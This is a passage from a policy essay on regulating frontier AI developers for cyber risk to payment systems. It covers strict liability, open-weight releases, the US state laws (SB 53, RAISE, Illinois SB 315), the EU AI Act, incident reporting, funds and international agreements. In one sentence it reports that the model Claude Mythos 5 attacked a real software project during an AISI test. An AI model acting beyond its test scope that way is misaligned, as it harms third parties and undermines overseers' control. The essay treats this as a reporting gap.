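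Strict liability, under which care is no defence, also affects whether a developer releases a model generally. Suppose even a careful general release adds £10 million a year to the expected harm and earns the developer £6 million a year more than selling only to vetted users. A careful developer would choose general release under negligence but not under strict liability, because it would then expect to be £4 million a year worse off.

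Strict liability can also discourage useful releases, because dual-use models do good that their makers are not paid for. If the general release let small companies find and repair flaws, and those repairs were worth £15 million a year to them, society would gain £11 million overall. The developer would still refuse to release the model, because it would pay for all the harm and collect only part of the benefit. This is the developers' best objection, and it is stronger for cyber than for most dangerous products, because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying for defensive use, or by setting the developer's share of the damages below 100%.

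Proving a case against a developer would often be impossible, because victims rarely know which model an attacker used. The developer's records could identify it, but if an intruder planned the attack with a hosted model and then waited 45 days, the records of the planning would have been deleted under the default 30-day retention period, unless the developer had already noticed something and kept them. With an open-weight model, the developer has no records to search.

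In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made the pills, so California's Supreme Court let them claim from manufacturers according to market share. The pills were much the same whoever made them, but AI models differ, so the same rule would make a developer with strong safeguards pay for harm done with the model of a rival that had none.

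The damage could also exceed what any developer can pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages to smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Suppose that of every 100 incidents, 99 cost £10 million each and one costs £100 billion, of which the developer could pay only £10 billion. To make up the missing £90 billion, courts would have to add about £900 million to each small claim. The logic is sound, but the size of the award would depend almost entirely on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

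New EU rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A person can claim for injury or for damage to private property or data without proving that the maker was careless. The rules do not cover a shop's lost sales, and they exempt free software supplied non-commercially.

### The case for open models

People who publish open-weight models object that they cannot see what users do with a model, recall it, or stop a stranger from removing its safeguards. Many earn nothing from publishing, so even a small expected liability would outweigh the gain. A university or volunteer group would stop, while a large company could buy insurance or take the risk. A strict rule could therefore leave a few firms in control of who may use the strongest tools.

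These objections have some merit for payments. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending a developer a list of its weaknesses. No government can switch the model off, and a euro area bank that relied on such a model would have been unaffected in June. If publishers stopped releasing these models, banks without approved access would lose their best alternative.

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, which is a reason to test the model thoroughly first. A company that hosts its model can still correct a mistake after release, as Anthropic did when it added a filter. The harm from a mistake depends on what attackers already have. Publishing a model no better than five others that are already available adds little risk, but publishing the first one to match a restricted model ends the head start of every bank still making repairs.

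## Could bank rules be applied to AI developers?

Bank supervisors ask banks how they would cope with a crisis before one happens. Three American states and the EU have begun to ask AI developers similar questions, though their laws are newer and looser than the rules for banks.

### What AI law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) calculations, and all three put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

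These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must follow it, summarise their risk tests whenever they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois goes further by not relying only on documents that developers write about themselves (Cooley, 2026). From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether each large developer complied with its framework. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

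The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The table sets the main tools of bank supervision beside these laws.

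| Tool | What it would mean for an AI developer | American state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation as systemically important | Extra duties if its models could do the most damage | Automatic, by computing power and revenue | By computing power, or by decision of the European Commission |
| Impact tolerance | A limit on the harm a failed safeguard may cause | Developer sets its own risk thresholds | Developer sets limits under a voluntary code |
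| Assuming that defences fail | Plans for jailbreaks, stolen models and dishonest insiders | Framework must cover responses to incidents | General duty to reduce risks |
| Scenario tests | An authority chooses the tests | Developer chooses them | Developer runs them, and the Commission can run its own |
| Incident reports | Fast reports of misuse and near misses | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | "Without undue delay" |
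| Protected information-sharing | Warnings to banks and rivals without legal risk | Reports stay confidential and pass between government bodies | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Fund paid into in advance | Contributions that rise with the risk | None | None |

### Which developers should count?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. American law already takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A developer required to keep a competent safety team is ready for its next model as well as its current one.

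The danger from an AI developer does not always grow with the company's size. A small company that publishes a capable open-weight model could do more damage than a large one that guards its model well. INSEAD Knowledge makes the same point about technology firms in general. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation.

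Computing power is also a crude measure of danger. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes starting with the 10^26 threshold because it is usable now, and later replacing it with a test of what a model can do. He would leave that decision to a government agency, since established developers would want a threshold that suited them.

### Tolerances and failed safeguards

A British bank has to decide how late wages may arrive before the harm becomes intolerable. An AI developer could similarly set a limit on how long a known jailbreak may stay open. In several of the attacks that Microsoft described, AI agents gained privileged access in under three hours, so a 24-hour limit would leave time for eight such break-ins in a row. A useful limit would probably need to be an hour or two. The developer could meet it by switching off the model's cyber abilities until the jailbreak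 was fixed, though this would also cut off defenders.

A limit for each developer would still miss the combined risk. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models without safeguards, which together raise the yearly chance of a shared payment outage from 1% to 2%. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers switch to another and the chance stays at 2%. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds no risk, although the five together have doubled it. An authority would have to set a combined limit for all of them, as the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee does for payments.

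The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* deals with part of this problem. It lets a developer ignore the risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

The New York act, however, lets developers write their own thresholds and fines them for breaking their own frameworks, which rewards vague promises. A promise to take "appropriate steps" is much harder to break than a promise to delay any model that can take over a simulated company network. Supervisors can challenge a bank that sets itself a lax tolerance, but the act gives New York's office no explicit power to reject a weak framework. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the act covers. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

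British rules also make a bank assume that an attacker has already got in. A developer under the same rule would have to plan for its safeguards failing. It would decide in advance whose accounts to close, which records it would need, and how to warn the makers of the software under attack. The developer of an open-weight model would have to carry out most of that plan before release, because afterwards it has no accounts to close. It could use the model to search widely used payment software for flaws, and give the makers 90 days to fix them before publishing the weights.

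### Tests that somebody else sets

In a bank stress test, according to Kathryn Judge in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the regulator usually writes the scenario, the bank supplies data, and the regulator uses its own model to work out how the bank would fare. The bank therefore cannot pick a mild scenario, which British banks did before the financial crisis. The American state laws, by contrast, let AI developers design their own tests, and the Illinois auditor checks only whether a developer did what its framework promised.

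A bank stress test can show how much more capital a bank needs, and the regulator can order the bank to raise it. An AI test might find that a model took over a simulated network in 6 attempts out of 10, but that result does not determine what the developer should do next. The authority would have to decide beforehand what such a result would lead to, such as release only to approved users. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal based partly on the international bank rules called Basel III, starts from this gap between finding a risk and acting on it. It also warns that reviewing one model at a time misses risks that build up across the industry. The proposal covers the models that developers use internally, which may be more capable than any on sale.

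A safeguard can pass extensive testing and still let many attacks through. If testers try 1,000 times to get past it and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, attackers who made a million attempts would succeed about 3,000 times. Attackers also invent methods that the testers never thought of.

### What developers must report, and to whom

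Euro area banks must report a major incident within 24 hours of discovering it. New York and Illinois give AI developers 72 hours, and California gives them 15 days. Attackers can now exploit a newly published flaw within hours, so a warning that arrives after 15 days would usually be too late to help prevent an attack.

The definitions are a bigger weakness than the deadlines. New York and California count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight" and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In the AI-assisted attacks that American agencies described in December, people still chose the targets, and a developer could argue that this was meaningful oversight. It could also argue that a shop's lost sales are not property damage, which would exclude much of the cost of a payment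 outage.

The theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If criminals stole a model with strong cyber abilities, the developer might have nothing to report until the harm was enormous, but banks would need the warning immediately. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack probably would not have counted either. Other developers would want to study a near miss like this.

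The EU's definition of a serious incident includes disruption of critical infrastructure, which could cover payment systems. But the disruption must be "serious and irreversible", and most payment outages are temporary.

Reports under the New York act are exempt from public-records requests, which should make developers more candid. The state's office can pass the reports to other government bodies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange them over a secure platform that financial regulators already use, though banks would still not see them. The office must also consider sending each report to the attorney general, who can sue the developer, so candour carries some risk. Kashyap and Wetherilt advise that a bank should not automatically face a penalty for reporting a weakness, and the same approach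 would help with AI developers.

A simple addition would be a duty to warn the organisations at risk. A developer that learned of an attack on payment software could alert FS-ISAC, which would pass the warning to its members.

### A fund paid into in advance

Banks in the euro area paid for eight years into a common fund, now worth about €80 billion, that can help wind up a failing bank. No AI law sets up anything similar for victims of misuse.

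In the ten-bank example, general release of a dangerous model added £50 million a year to the expected cost of an outage. If developers paid that amount into a fund each year, it would take 100 years to cover the £5 billion cost of a single outage. If an outage happened sooner, the government would have to lend the shortfall and recover it from developers later.

The fund's main benefit would be to encourage developers to add safeguards before any outage. If a developer owed £50 million a year for a model without safeguards and nothing for a safe one, it would save money by spending £20 million on safeguards. The right charge would be hard to estimate, though, because nobody has good data on how often misuse of a particular model leads to an outage.

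Existing and proposed levies do not charge a careless developer more than a careful one of the same size. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office. Thomas proposes a charge on companies that rent out computing power, which would raise money even when people run open-weight models on American computers. Both charges would pay for supervision.

### Where the analogy fails

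A bank's outage ends when its service returns, but the risk from an AI model can continue after its developer withdraws it. Attackers keep any flaws they have already found with the model, and if the developer has published the weights, they keep the model too. The added risk lasts until defenders repair their systems. If expected losses start at £50 million a year and repairs halve them every year, the total comes to about £100 million. If banks never replace their oldest systems, the total has no limit. Bank rules focus largely on recovery, and rules for AI developers would have to focus more on the decision to release a model.

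Central banks can also lend overnight to a healthy bank that is waiting for payments, because they can create the money at once. Victims of AI misuse need repaired software and people to install it, and no authority can create either on demand. The nearest equivalent might be giving defenders emergency access to the best models. At the price of Claude Mythos 5.2, using 100 million tokens to search a bank's systems for flaws costs at most $4,000, so one search at each of 5,000 small banks would cost no more than $20 million. A government could require developers to keep capacity available for these searches. But banks would still need staff to deal with the results.

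Bank supervisors are responsible only for banks. A flaw in common software can stop hospitals, power companies and payments at once, and a supervisor who sees only the banks cannot tell whose repairs matter most. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It can reach a California company with customers in Manhattan, but not a criminal running a downloaded model in a country that does not enforce American court rulings.

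### Who would do the supervising?

The ECB assigns a team to each large bank. The nearest thing to a bank supervisor for AI is a new office inside the New York department that regulates banks and insurers. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the office made that hire in September. By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Outside auditors are scarce too. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the Illinois law's delay until 2028 as time to build the expertise the law needs.

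Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far beyond normal government pay scales. Fifty of them would cost $50 million, a small sum for the industry. He proposes a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must join FINRA and pay for it, and a government agency supervises it. An AI version could pay market salaries and write rules quickly.

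In July, the Trump administration was considering a Finra-like body to vet leading AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Google and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, had backed the idea.

Developers might capture a regulator they fund. Thomas therefore wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the regulator's board by two or three, and wants the supervising agency to write a rule itself if the regulator fails to. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same money and freedom, but doubts that it would. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts only a narrow role for self-regulation and argues that it cannot replace public oversight.

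Thomas does not consider the Federal Reserve, which runs Fedwire, for the supervising role. Whichever agency takes that role will need advice from people who understand the damage a payment outage can do. Otherwise, it will judge models only by the kinds of harm it already understands.

### What governments have agreed with each other

State and EU laws apply only within their borders, and international bodies have so far produced requests and promises. In a non-binding statement, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies, "encourages" countries to monitor AI's effect on cyber risk and respond to it.

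In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He asked governments to support the safe release of frontier models as a priority. Many countries have no procedures for managing the release of such models, he wrote, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. The letter creates no duty, and the board's members are mostly financial authorities with no power over AI developers. The board has also drafted good practices for AI use inside financial firms, which RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026) reported would be final by the end of the year. These practices cover how banks use models, not what developers release.

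On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help banks if they arrived quickly, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, home to most leading developers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

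Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments would have to agree to any such framework.

The history of bank regulation suggests that international standards can work but may take years to agree. Supervisors from the main economies formed the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses abroad, and agreed their first common capital standard in 1988. The standard was not legally binding, but countries wrote it into their own laws, partly because a bank that fell short risked trouble in foreign markets. Governments could likewise make access to their markets depend on AI developers meeting a common standard. Thomas reports that Google favours a system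 in which each country tests its own companies' models and others accept the results. That would suit Europe's banks only if they trusted American tests. Market access rules may also fail to stop open-weight models, which can spread without anyone's permission.

### The case against

Rules may entrench the largest developers. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.025% for one with $40 billion. Thomas replies that the cost is tiny compared with the price of the computing power a frontier developer needs anyway, and the state laws exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties. That answers much of the objection, though a company just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there. Having fewer developers would also be bad for payments, because more banks would depend on the same one.

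AI may advance faster than the rules. Illinois signed its law in July 2026, and its audits begin 18 months later. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, models will handle tasks about 14 times as long by the time the audits begin. Rules that limit how long a jailbreak may go unfixed, or how much damage a failure may do, can stay useful for several generations of models, while rules that specify a number of calculations or a type of attack become outdated quickly. New York's office can also write new rules without waiting for legislators.

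The most practical objection is that compliance takes people away from defence. The ESRB admits that existing rules on testing and approving changes prevent accidents but can slow banks' repairs. AI developers would have the same problem. If a model caused a serious incident in 2027, its developer might have to report it to New York's office, two Illinois authorities, California's emergency services and the European Commission, with different deadlines and forms, while the experts needed for those reports were also trying to stop the harm. Legislators could agree on one form and one deadline. New York already allows its office to accept a report made under an equivalent federal standard, if Congress or a federal agency ever creates one.
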